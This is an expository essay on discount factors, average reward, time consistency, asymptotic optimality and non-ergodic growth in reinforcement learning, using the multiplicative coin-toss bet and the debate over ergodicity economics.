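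1. A reward rᵢ from the first m steps appears in the returns G₁ to Gᵢ, with weights that run from γ^(i−1) up to 1. These weights add up to (1−γ^i)/(1−γ), which becomes 1−γ^i after we multiply by 1−γ. The reward therefore counts almost fully unless it comes near the start of the life, where few returns include it. Over all m rewards, the missing weights γ^i add up to less than γ/(1−γ).

2. A reward that comes j steps after step m appears in all m returns, although it isn't part of Uₘ. Its total weight, again multiplied by 1−γ, is less than γ^j. Over all later rewards, these extra weights also add up to less than γ/(1−γ).

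3. The missing weights lower the total and the extra weights raise it, so the error is at most γ/(1−γ) in either direction. Dividing by m gives

| (1−γ) · (G₁ + … + Gₘ)/m − Uₘ | ≤ γ / ((1−γ)m).

At γ = 0.9, the two averages differ by at most 0.01 after 900 steps. At γ = 0.99, it takes 9,900 steps to reach the same bound. For every γ, the difference approaches zero as the number of steps, m, grows.

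This argument doesn't use states, probabilities or a policy. The average reward doesn't have to converge either. If Uₘ keeps rising and falling, the averaged returns rise and fall with it. Sutton and Barto's textbook gives an informal version for a reward sequence with no beginning or end. Each reward appears exactly once at every possible delay, so its total weight is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1−γ). If the sequence has a first step, the only change is the addition of edge terms.

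γ drops out of the objective even without ergodicity, as long as every moment of the agent's life counts equally. In the one-way choice between a patient and a quick action, with γ = 0.9, the return from the first step multiplied by 1−γ is 0.9 for the patient agent and 1.22 for the quick one. From every later step it is 1 for the patient agent and 0.8 for the quick one. The patient agent's average over the first three steps is already higher, at 0.967 compared with 0.940.

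But the agent has to choose at the first step, and the value from that step does depend on γ. An average over all moments gives almost no weight to the one moment when the agent decides. The stationary-weighted objective had the same problem when some choices are irreversible.

### The value from one moment and the average over a life

Hutter asks how the value seen from a single moment relates to the average over a whole life when the agent is very old. He allows any sequence of weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on that never increases and has a finite sum. The value from step k is then a weighted average of the rewards still to come:

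Vₖ = (wₖrₖ + wₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + …) / (wₖ + wₖ₊₁ + …).

With ordinary discounting, wₖ = γ^k, and Vₖ is the return Gₖ multiplied by 1−γ. Uₘ averages the rewards up to step m, while Vₖ depends only on the rewards still to come at step k. Hutter proves that, for every bounded sequence of rewards, if Uₘ converges as m grows and Vₖ converges as k grows, then their limits are equal.

For ordinary discounting, part of this follows from the bound above. If Vₖ converges, its running average converges to the same limit. The difference between Uₘ and that running average goes to zero, so Uₘ also has the same limit.

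The converse fails for ordinary discounting, because the average reward can converge when the discounted value does not. This happens even for the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Their average converges to 1/2, but the normalized discounted value is 1/(1+γ) whenever the next reward is 1 and γ/(1+γ) whenever it is 0. At γ = 0.9, the value alternates between 0.526 and 0.474.

Longer runs make the gap much wider. Suppose the agent receives one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average still tends to 1/2. But at γ = 0.9, the value is at least 0.994 at step 1,177, where a run of 49 ones begins, and at most 0.006 at step 1,226, where a run of 50 zeros begins. The effective horizon is 10 steps, so later runs barely affect the value at the start of either run.

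If the rewards come in alternating runs of 1s and 0s, each twice as long as the one before (one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on), the average reward never converges. It is 5/7 after 7 steps, 5/15 after 15, 21/31 after 31 and 21/63 after 63. In the long run, it swings between 1/3 and 2/3.

Whether Vₖ converges depends on how the agent's effective horizon changes with age. The effective horizon at step k, which Hutter calls the quasi-horizon, is the total weight from step k onward divided by wₖ. Under ordinary discounting, it is 1/(1−γ) at every age. With weights of 1/(k(k+1)), it is k+1, which grows in proportion to age. With weights of 1/(k(ln k)²), starting at step 2, it is about k·ln k, which grows faster than age.

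| Rewards | Average Uₘ | Vₖ with γ = 0.9 | Vₖ with weights 1/(k(k+1)) | Vₖ with weights 1/(k(ln k)²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Settles at 1/2 | Alternates between 0.474 and 0.526 | Settles at 1/2 | Settles at 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps | Settles at 1/2 | Swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | Settles at 1/2 | Settles at 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Settles at 1/2 |

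Hutter proves that if the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, Vₖ converges whenever the average reward does. The converse holds if the horizon grows at most in proportion to age. So when the horizon grows exactly in proportion to age, either both limits exist or neither does.

When rewards come in runs of ones and zeros, the average settles only if each run becomes short compared with the agent's age. A horizon proportional to age then covers more and more runs, so Vₖ settles too. A fixed horizon can fall inside a single run, so Vₖ may not settle. With a horizon that grows faster than age, Vₖ can average even over runs as long as the agent's whole past, so it settles in the doubling sequence although the average doesn't.

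The requirement that weights never increase is also necessary. If the reward is 1 at every odd step and 0 at every even step, and the weights at odd steps are 0, then Vₖ is always 0, although the average reward is 1/2.

### A discount factor near one is not the same as old age

Hutter's limits keep the weights fixed as the agent ages, whereas the earlier discussion of large discount factors kept the agent at one moment and let γ approach 1. The two kinds of limit can behave differently. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the value from the first step is 1/(1+γ), which tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1. But at any fixed γ, the value keeps alternating as the agent ages, so it has no limit.

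Classical results link the average to the limit as γ approaches 1. We can write the scaled return from the first step as a weighted average of the running averages Uₘ:

(1−γ) · G₁ = Σₘ (1−γ)² · m · γ^(m−1) · Uₘ.

The weights add up to 1 and shift towards larger m as γ approaches 1, so if the average Uₘ converges, the scaled return converges to the same limit. Georg Frobenius proved this in 1880. In 1914, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proved a converse for all bounded rewards. If the scaled return has a limit as γ approaches 1, then the average has the same limit, a type of result called a Tauberian theorem. So for bounded rewards, either both limits exist or neither does, with no assumption about ergodicity.

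In the doubling sequence, neither limit exists, but this is very hard to detect from the discounted values. The average swings between 1/3 and 2/3, but the scaled return swings only between about 0.497 and 0.503 as γ approaches 1, because discounting blends many runs together. A designer who computed the scaled return to two decimal places at several large discount factors would probably conclude that the average was 0.50.

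These theorems apply to one sequence of rewards, or to the expected rewards of one policy. Unlike Blackwell's theorem for finite problems, they don't guarantee that some single policy stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

### The agent that always postpones

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can collect a reward only once, at any step it chooses. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on.

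Suppose the agent always maximises the sum of the current reward and the next one. At the first step, it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At the second step, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It always plans to collect at the next step and never does, so it earns nothing. A longer fixed window doesn't help, because the best plan is always to collect at the end of the window, which moves one step later each time the agent waits.

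An agent that discounts with a fixed γ does collect. If it has already waited t steps, the next reward is (t+2)/(t+1) × (t+2)/(t+3) times the current one, and discounting multiplies this by γ. Waiting one more step is better only while

(t+2)² < 1/(1−γ).

The agent therefore waits for roughly the square root of its effective horizon. At γ = 0.9, it waits 2 steps and collects 3/4. At γ = 0.999, it waits 30 steps and collects 31/32, and at γ = 0.99999, it waits 315 steps and collects 316/317. These are all good results, but every policy that eventually collects stops being optimal once γ is high enough, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. As γ approaches 1, the optimal policies approach the policy of never collecting, which is the worst available.

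Hutter uses nearly the same example to argue against simply adding up rewards over a very long life. An agent that lives for m steps does best to collect at step m. He concludes that "immortal agents are lazy", because the best time to collect grows without limit as m does.

Average reward doesn't solve this problem. Since the agent collects only once, its average is 0 whatever it does. Suppose instead that collecting fixes the reward for all later steps, so an agent that waits t steps earns (t+1)/(t+2) per step from then on. Each extra step of waiting then raises the average toward 1, but waiting forever gives 0, so there is no best policy.

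### When does an agent keep to its plan?

The agent with the two-step window goes wrong because its priorities change with time. At step 1, it weights the rewards at steps 1 and 2 equally and ignores the reward at step 3, but at step 2 it weights the rewards at steps 2 and 3 equally. A discounting rule is time-consistent if an agent that follows it never has a reason to abandon its earlier plan just because time has passed.

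Lattimore and Hutter prove that a discounting rule is time-consistent if and only if, at each age, the agent's weights on all rewards still to come equal its original weights on them multiplied by a single positive number. This condition is sufficient because scaling every weight equally doesn't change which plan is best. It is necessary because if the ratio between, say, the weights on steps 10 and 20 changes as the agent gets older, we can choose rewards at those steps so that the agent prefers one at first and the other later.

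A common kind of rule weights a reward only by its delay. Of these rules, only ordinary discounting with a fixed γ is time-consistent, a result that Lattimore and Hutter trace to Robert Strotz in 1955. The weight must fall by the same factor for each extra step of delay, or the ratio between the weights of two rewards would change as the rewards came closer.

Hyperbolic discounting breaks this rule. With a weight of 1/(1+t) on a reward t days ahead, $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger amount. Thirty days later, the immediate $100 is worth 100 and the $110 a day away is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. Lattimore and Hutter cite experiments in which many people reverse their preferences in the same way.

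An agent that knows it will change its mind can take this into account. Lattimore and Hutter model such an agent as a game with one player for each time step, who chooses only that step's action. They prove that this game always has an equilibrium, a policy that no player has a reason to depart from if the others follow it. The postponing agent's game has two equilibria. In one, the agent would collect at any odd-numbered step, so it collects 1/2 immediately. In the other, it would collect at any even-numbered step, so it waits once and collects 2/3. Either is much better than postponing forever, but the theory doesn't specify which equilibrium the players should follow.

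Small inconsistencies in discounting do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss by summing the changes in the weights from one step to the next, so rounding errors in γ can't cause endless postponement. They also note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, which is a moving window, and that serious inconsistency seems rare in practice. In most strategic games, no reward keeps improving for as long as the player waits.

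### A horizon that grows with age

Discounting with a fixed γ is time-consistent, and so is discounting with any other weights that are attached to particular time steps rather than to delays. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines discounting this way, so the reward at step k has the same weight whenever the agent considers it.

Hutter recommends weights of 1/k², which make an agent look about as far ahead as it has already lived, without its designer having to pick a time scale. He suggests that people behave somewhat like this, since a person aged k rarely plans more than about k years ahead. The closely related weights 1/(k(k+1)) are simple to work with because the weights from step k onwards add up to exactly 1/k, so half of the remaining weight at age k falls on the next k steps.

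With these weights, an agent that first meets the postponing problem at age 1 collects immediately. If it first meets the problem at age 100, it waits 6 steps and collects 7/8, and if at age 1,000, it waits 21 steps and collects 22/23. The agent becomes more patient with age, but it always carries out the plan it made.

In the one-way choice, the patient action beats the quick one at age k only if 0.2 is greater than 5/k, so only if the agent is more than 25 steps old. An agent that faces the choice at birth therefore takes the quick action and earns 0.8 per step forever. Becoming more farsighted later doesn't help, because the agent can't reverse its choice.

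Repeated risks lead to the same difficulty. Suppose the delivery robot knows that each direct trip carries a 1% risk of destruction. With weights of 1/(k(k+1)), it prefers the direct route until it is about 1,200 steps old and then switches permanently to the safe route. By then it has made about 120 direct trips, so about 70% of such robots are destroyed before they switch. Lowering the risk to 0.1% per trip hardly changes this share, because the robot then keeps using the direct route for about ten times as long. A growing horizon eventually exceeds any threshold in the problem, but the agent may have made an irreversible mistake by then.

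### When can a learner catch up with an informed agent?

So far the agent has known how its environment works, but a learner knows only that its environment belongs to some class of environments. The natural standard for judging a learner is an informed agent, which knows from the start which environment it is in. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, calls a policy self-optimising if, in every environment in the class, its value approaches the best value an informed agent could achieve.

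Hutter shows that self-optimising policies exist for finite Markov decision processes in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. He calls these problems ergodic, but his condition is much weaker than the one used here. It amounts to requiring that the problem be communicating, so the agent can recover from any experiment.

In his proof for average reward over a life of m steps, the agent acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the policy that looks best. In a life of a million steps, it explores for 10,000, or 1% of its life. The error in its estimates is also of the order of 1%, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. More generally, the shortfall in average reward shrinks like m^(−1/3), multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem.

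For discounted value, the strategy works only if the horizon grows without limit as the agent ages. At γ = 0.9, ten steps of exploration use up 65% of the weight on the future, at any age. With weights of 1/(k(k+1)), an agent aged 10,000 can explore for 100 steps and use up only 1%. Hutter's condition is that the ratio of each weight to the one before it approaches 1. Weights of 1/k² meet it, but powers of γ don't. This agrees with an older result that, for any γ below 1, an agent choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts can settle permanently on the worse one, even if it makes the best possible use of its beliefs.

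Hutter also proves that a Bayesian agent is self-optimising whenever any policy is. This agent gives each environment in the class a prior probability and maximises its expected value under those probabilities. If the true environment has prior probability w, the agent's shortfall in it is at most 1/w times any other policy's prior-weighted average shortfall across the class. If it were larger, the other policy would have a higher expected value, and the Bayesian agent would have chosen it. So if some policy's shortfall tends to zero in every environment, the Bayesian agent's does too.

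Some classes of environments have no self-optimising policy. Suppose an agent starts in front of two doors and can never come back through either. In one possible environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the right door to 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in earns 1 per step. A learner that picks the left door with probability q falls short of this by an average of 1−q per step in the first environment and q in the second, so its expected loss is at least 1/2 per step in one of them. Later experience cannot reduce this loss, because the agent cannot go back and choose again.

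One response is to accept a weaker guarantee. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) separates traps from actions that cause only a temporary loss, and gives conditions under which some policy achieves at least the average reward that remains possible after the worst early mistakes. This guarantee is useful if that average is still worth having. It doesn't help in the two-door example, because the average that remains possible after the worst mistake is 0, and every policy achieves at least that.

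### Optimal from here on

Another response is to judge the agent only from its current position. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) calls a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its value and the best value still available shrinks to zero over time. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap up to the present shrinks to zero, which allows the agent to keep making serious errors as long as they become rare.

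Under both definitions, past disasters don't count against the agent. Once it is stuck where every action earns 0, every action is the best available. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent that destroys itself at the first step is therefore asymptotically optimal. With the two doors, an agent that chooses the wrong one can likewise meet this standard.

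Even so, the standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal across all deterministic environments that a computer program could simulate, because an environment can run a copy of the policy and give a reward of 1 only for actions the policy would not choose. They also show that a non-computable policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal with a fixed γ, but that no policy can be if the discount weights are 1/(k(k+1)).

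The argument about growing horizons uses two actions, up, which earns 1/2, and down, which earns slightly less. In some environments, playing down on every step from t to 2t unlocks a reward of 1 on every later step. At step t, half of the remaining discount weight lies beyond step 2t, so this plan is worth almost 3/4, while playing up forever is worth 1/2. But the agent can find out whether the reward exists only by playing down for as many steps as it has already taken. If it keeps trying and there is no such reward, its average value stays below the best possible by a fixed amount. If it eventually stops trying, there is an environment in which it never gets the reward.

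A growing horizon makes learning possible in communicating problems but impossible in this much larger class. In a communicating problem, the amount of exploration the agent needs depends on the environment, and a growing horizon eventually far exceeds it, whereas in the larger class the necessary exploration can grow as fast as the horizon. With a fixed γ, each attempt at exploration has to cover only a fixed number of steps, and the agent can make these attempts more and more rarely.

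Lattimore and Hutter also prove that, for any computable discount, no policy that chooses a fixed action after each history is strongly optimal in this class. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* later constructed a strongly optimal agent, called Inq, which explores partly at random. The proof requires a bounded horizon, and the paper tentatively suggests that no agent with an unbounded horizon could be strongly optimal.

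*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything, since anything it hasn't tried might turn out to be better. If the environment contains a fatal trap, the agent will eventually try that too. Agents designed to learn quickly in ergodic problems have the same weakness.

A Bayesian agent can avoid this outcome by giving up exploration. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with a prior over all computable environments, may decide that further experiments aren't worth the risk. In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. The conjecture fails because AIXI eventually stops exploring. Whether it stops too early depends on its prior. A prior that exaggerates the danger can keep it from ever trying a harmless action that would have earned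 more reward.

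## Does an average over possible futures describe the one life an agent gets?

Most of the objectives so far are expected values, which average over all the lives an agent might have. The agent gets only one of these lives, and the average may describe that life badly. In the gamble between two permanent states, for example, the expected average reward was 0.5, although every life averaged either 0 or 1.

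The time average is the average reward along one endless life. The ensemble average is the average reward at one moment over many parallel lives, which is the expected reward at that moment. Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic if, with probability 1, the time average equals the ensemble average at every step. This definition applies to the rewards under one policy, so it differs from the ergodicity of a problem.

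By the first of two theorems in a 2026 paper, rewards are ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other, the chain is aperiodic and the starting state is drawn from the stationary distribution. A stationary start gives every step the same expected reward, which is also why γ drops out of the stationary-weighted objective. By a law of large numbers, the time average then converges to that expected reward in almost every life. In the two-state chain from the proof, the expected reward and the long-run time average are both 0.75.

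The second theorem allows any start and transient states, but the two averages need to agree only at distant steps. Only this theorem needs the chain to be aperiodic. If the clear-out policy starts full or bare with equal probability, its expected reward is 1.5 every day, and every life averages 1.5 too. If it starts full, the expected reward alternates between 3 and 0 and never settles at 1.5.

The average reward over one life can match the average over possible futures even when the total reward fluctuates widely. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that moves at random between a state worth +1 and a state worth −1. The paper argues that the agent's rewards are not ergodic because the variance of their total grows without limit. But the total after n steps is typically about √n in size, so the average per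 step is about 1/√n, which shrinks to the expected reward of 0. The first theorem covers this example and contradicts the paper's claim.

### A favourable bet that ruins almost everyone

The average over possible futures can differ from the average over time in a single life when the size of each reward depends on how much the agent has already accumulated. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) uses a repeated coin toss of this kind to argue that economic theory assumes ergodicity where it doesn't hold.

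In the version used in reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a wealth of 100 and stakes a fraction α of its current wealth each round. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails removes 40%. Expected wealth therefore grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05α per round, which is highest when the agent stakes everything.

After two rounds of betting everything, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, which is exactly 5% growth per round, but the agent loses money in three of the four cases. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so the agent needs about 56% heads to end with more than it started with. The chance of this is 38% after 10 rounds, 14% after 100 and about 1 in 7,000 after 1,000.

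Logarithms turn the repeated multiplication into a sum. Each round adds either ln(1 + 0.5α) or ln(1 − 0.4α) to the logarithm of wealth. By the law of large numbers, the average addition per round converges, in almost every life, to

g(α) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5α) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4α) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1α − 0.2α²).

This is the growth rate of a single life. It is highest when 0.1 = 0.4α, so at α = 0.25.

| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Growth of a single life per round | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds |
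|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.40% | about 5,400 |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% | about 50,000 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | 100 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | practically 0 |

If the agent stakes all its wealth every round, its expected wealth after 1,000 rounds is about 10²³. Nearly all of that expected value comes from lives in which about 71% of the tosses are heads, and the chance of such a life is less than 1 in 10³⁰.

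### Why a different discount factor doesn't help

Suppose the reward in each round is the change in wealth. With wealth W, the expected reward is 0.05αW. A larger stake raises this reward and also raises the expected wealth available for every later round. Each term of the expected discounted sum therefore increases with α, and so does the total, which for a constant stake is

5α / (1 − γ(1 + 0.05α)).

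At γ = 0.9, staking everything scores 90.9 and staking a quarter scores 14.1. Staking everything still scores higher at γ = 0, when only the next round counts, by 5 to 1.25. Its sum is finite only when γ is below 1/1.05, or about 0.952, and it has the higher score at every such γ. Above that limit, its score is infinite. Changing the discount factor therefore doesn't fix the problem, which comes from taking the expectation.

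Average reward also takes an expectation before letting time go to infinity. It still steers the delivery robot away from the dangerous route, where the expected average falls to 0. In the coin toss, however, the expected gain per round grows without limit for any stake above zero, so all those stakes tie. Over any fixed number of rounds, the full stake has the highest expected gain. Baumann and colleagues conclude in both papers that average-reward methods don't solve the problem.

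Averaging the gains along one life, without an expectation, would at least rule out the full stake, because that average tends to 0. But the average would be infinite for stakes of both 10% and 25%, so unlike the growth rate, it couldn't rank them.

If the reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth, each round has the same expected reward, g(α), however rich the agent is. The expected discounted sum is then g(α)/(1−γ). As in an ergodic problem, γ scales the sum without changing how the stakes rank, so a stake of 25% is best at every γ.

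### Learning the transformation from data

The 2023 paper by Baumann and colleagues tested this change of reward with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained it for 100,000 episodes and then ran the resulting policy for 100 lives of 1,000 rounds each:

| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
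| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

Over a million lives, the first policy's mean rose to about 48,000, well above the mean of 15,883 for the logarithmic reward. The policy roughly maximized the expected value, but it ruined most agents. The logarithmic agent's results are close to what a constant stake of 10% would produce, so it had probably learned to stake less than the optimal 25%. Some agents trained on transformed rewards got stuck staking nothing.

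A designer who knows the rules of the game can choose the logarithm by hand. To learn a suitable transformation without knowing the rules, Baumann and colleagues look for a function h of the accumulated return whose changes have a constant variance. If v(u) is the variance of the next change when the return is u, the function is

h(x) = ∫ 1/√v(u) du, up to x.

At full stake, the next change is +0.5u or −0.4u, so its standard deviation is 0.45u. The integral of 1/(0.45u) is ln(u)/0.45, again the logarithm up to a constant factor. In practice, the method estimates v by fitting a smooth curve to the squared changes of one run as a function of the return. Constant variance is weaker than ergodicity, since it doesn't ensure that successive changes are independent or have the same mean.

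Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning often uses an exponential transformation instead. Baumann and colleagues show that this transformation suits returns that grow with the logarithm of time, as when a robot arm quickly covers most of the distance to its target and then slows down. Returns in the coin toss grow exponentially, and a risk-averse agent trained with the exponential transformation learned to bet nothing.

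They also combined the learned transformation with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, and changed the physics between training and testing. When they doubled the length of the pole in a pole-balancing task, the transformation helped slightly. When they lengthened one link of a robot arm by half in a reaching task, the transformed version still succeeded, while the standard one scored close to the minimum. These results come from five runs per method and measure robustness to a changed model, not the growth of a single life. The method also needs a whole run of returns before it can fit the transformation h, which depends only on the return so far but should probably also depend on the state in harder problems.

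### Adding the growth rate to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the usual rewards and change the objective to

(1−λ) · expected discounted sum + λ · growth rate of a single life,

where λ is between 0 and 1. They first study returns that follow geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of random compound growth. If state s has average growth μₛ and volatility σₛ, the growth rate of a single life is the sum over states of dπ(s) · (μₛ − σₛ²/2). Volatility lowers growth because a loss shrinks the base for later gains. The coin toss isn't a Brownian motion, but the same formula gives 0.05α − 0.101α², which peaks at a stake of 24.7%.

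When the dynamics are unknown, their algorithm estimates growth from the last N rewards by summing them, taking the Nth root of the sum's absolute value, and restoring the sign. They tested it in two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft with N = 2 and balancing a pole with N = 5. Its median reward over 100 episodes was higher than that of ordinary multi-step Q-learning for every positive λ they tried in the landing task and for most in the balancing task. With λ = 1, the algorithm also learned a winning strategy in the coin toss.

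It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from measuring growth. A geometric mean multiplies growth factors, whereas this estimator takes a root of a sum, which mainly compresses large totals. Sheng and Baumann also describe the rewards in the pole task as relatively ergodic, so there should have been little gap between the two averages to correct.

### Training over repeated rounds

A third proposal changes neither the reward nor the objective. In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) let an agent face the same choice several times within each training episode, so that it experiences the compounding.

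In the first test, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2, and a risky one doubles it or, with probability p, halves it. The risky action has the higher expected value when p is below 0.53, but the higher growth rate only when p is below 0.37. Agents that made one decision per episode switched to the safe action near p = 0.53. With more decisions per episode, the switch moved towards 0.37. In the second test, an agent chose what fraction of its wealth to bet, and the bet either tripled the stake or left a fifth of it. As the number of rounds rose from 1 to 20, the learned fractions moved from nearly all or nothing to close to those that maximize growth.

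These results need explaining, because the second test still rewarded the agent for its raw gain in wealth. Whenever the bet is favourable, staking everything maximises the expected gain over 20 rounds, as it does over one. With an even chance of winning, for example, the full stake multiplies wealth by about 12,000 on average over 20 rounds. About 87% of that average comes from episodes with at least 18 wins, which happen about once in 5,000 episodes. An agent that learns from one episode at a time mostly sees the others, where smaller stakes do better.

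The method therefore seems to work because the agent estimates the expected value badly. More data or a better estimator could lead it back to the risky policy. The 2023 experiment gives some reason for concern, because Baumann and colleagues attribute PPO's ruinous policy to the few very lucky episodes it encountered during training.

### Measuring risk instead of expected reward

*Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) replaces the expected reward at each step with a risk measure and averages that over time. Its main example is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction τ of outcomes. CVaR is almost the ordinary mean when τ is near 1 and depends only on the worst cases when τ is near 0.

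Rojas and Lee want a risk measure that an agent can compute from finite memory and keep revising as its environment or its attitude to risk changes. The risk of the total reward at a fixed date doesn't qualify because later observations can't affect it, and moving the date to infinity would require infinite memory. Another common kind of measure defines today's risk recursively from tomorrow's. They argue that this requires a consistent ranking of risks over time, which leaves no room for revision. An ergodic risk measure needs only a finite stretch of recent experience and doesn't require such consistency.

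In one experiment, an agent could stay in either of two states, and it became more risk-averse as its τ fell from near 1 to near 0 during its life. Over 50 runs, it first learned to stay in one state and then moved to the other as τ fell. In another experiment, the reward distributions changed, and the agent kept finding the state with the better CVaR.

CVaR makes the agent cautious about individual rewards, but it doesn't remove the difference between one life and the average over many. Rojas and Lee assume that each environment is communicating or that the policy has a single recurrent class, which rules out most causes of that difference. CVaR also gives the wrong answer in the coin toss, where it never prefers a stake of 25%. Doubling the stake doubles the gains and the losses alike, so an agent that maximizes the CVaR of the percentage change in wealth stakes everything when τ is above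 0.9 and nothing when τ is below 0.9.

### Can growth explain discounting?

An agent that cares about how fast its wealth grows may discount later payments without any separate preference for having money early. *Microfoundations of discounting* (Adamou, Berman and colleagues, 2021) derives two familiar discount functions this way, from just a choice between a payment x after a steps and a larger payment y after b steps.

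Suppose wealth compounds at a rate r per step, and an agent chooses between a payment x at time a and a payment y at a later time b by comparing its wealth at time b. The early payment will have grown to x(1+r)^(b−a). The agent is indifferent if y equals this amount, so each extra step of delay multiplies the value of a payment by 1/(1+r). This is ordinary discounting, with the growth rate of wealth in place of an interest rate. If wealth doesn't compound, r is 0 and the agent doesn't discount.

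If wealth doesn't compound, but the agent can take another opportunity as soon as it receives a payment, it compares gains per step, x/a and y/b. It values a payment in inverse proportion to its delay, which is a form of hyperbolic discounting. As the payments come closer, this agent switches from the later $110 to the earlier $100, just as the hyperbolic discounter did, although it maximises its rate of gain both times.

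The 2023 paper by Baumann and colleagues suggests that this approach might eventually make γ unnecessary as a setting of the algorithm. Their 2026 paper calls the explicit link to reinforcement learning an open question. There are at least two obstacles. A reinforcement learner's growth rate depends on its policy, so a γ derived from growth would change with the policy. Also, inverse-delay weights, like the hyperbolic weights discussed earlier, have no finite sum.

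### Does an agent have to prefer growth?

Expected utility theory, the standard account of risky choice in economics, scores each outcome by how good it is and averages the scores. If the score is the logarithm of wealth, expected utility after n rounds of the coin toss is ln(100) + n·g(α), so the best stake is again 25% for any n. Investors call this rule for choosing the stake the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly's 1956 work. The arithmetic is the same in both theories, but Peters derives the logarithm from the way wealth compounds, while in expected utility theory it describes one possible attitude to risk.

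Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue that ergodicity economics, the programme Peters started, is traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. They also say that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology, and that the programme's criticisms of expected utility rest on a misunderstanding. Ford later illustrated the misunderstanding in an online comment, arguing that any finite series of compounding bets can be rewritten as a single bet on the final result. Two rounds at full stake are one gamble between 225, 90, 90 and 36, and expected utility can rank it without reference to time.

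An agent that values wealth by its square root maximizes its expected utility by staking 50% of its wealth in every round, however many rounds there are. Its growth rate in a single life is then zero, and after 1,000 rounds, an agent that stakes 25% on the same tosses is richer than it with a probability of about 96%. The square-root agent accepts this because it may be enormously richer in the other 4% of cases. The dynamics of the game don't make that preference inconsistent.

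Growth can also be a poor guide when a gamble isn't repeated for long. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, compare two prospects for someone with $10,000. The first reduces it to half a cent over three rounds. The second gives a 99.9% chance of $10 million and a 0.1% chance of nothing. The first is better by the growth criterion, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of losing everything outweighs all possible gains. Logarithmic utility gives the same ranking, but an expected utility theorist can use a different utility function.

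Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, respond to another criticism, that ergodicity economics applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They say that uncertainty is large where their model operates, and that laboratory experiments have favoured its predictions over those of expected utility theory. Experiments on how people choose can't settle how people, or a machine, ought to choose. The coin toss supports them about the uncertainty. At a stake of 25%, about 31% of lives are still below their starting wealth after 100 rounds, and about 4% after 1,000. The growth rate becomes certain only in the limit, while the spread of wealth keeps widening. But this also helps the critics, since an agent with a finite life has to decide how to weigh outcomes that remain uncertain.

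For reinforcement learning, the more important limitation is that the coin-toss example depends on unbounded rewards. In a finite problem with one recurrent class, almost every life has a time average equal to the expected average reward. An accumulating total doesn't change this by itself. Baumann and colleagues mention a robot that should travel as far as possible. Its total distance never settles into a stationary distribution, but its rewards can still be ergodic if each step adds about the same distance however far the robot has already gone. Capping wealth would make the coin toss finite too, but if the cap were very high, any realistic life would look the same as without it.

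Which average matters also depends on whether agents share their results. Suppose several agents stake everything on separate tosses and divide their total wealth equally after each round. Over the long run, the wealth of two agents shrinks by about 0.2% per round, that of three grows by 1.6%, and that of a hundred grows by 4.9%, almost the full expected 5%. An owner who can pool the wealth of many agents therefore has good reason to maximise expected wealth, even though the same policy would ruin almost any agent betting alone.

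## Is the discount part of the goal, and how can a single unrepeatable life be judged?

An owner who can pool the earnings of many agents may want a different policy from an owner who relies on a single agent. The right objective therefore depends partly on what the owner wants, and the right discount factor may too.

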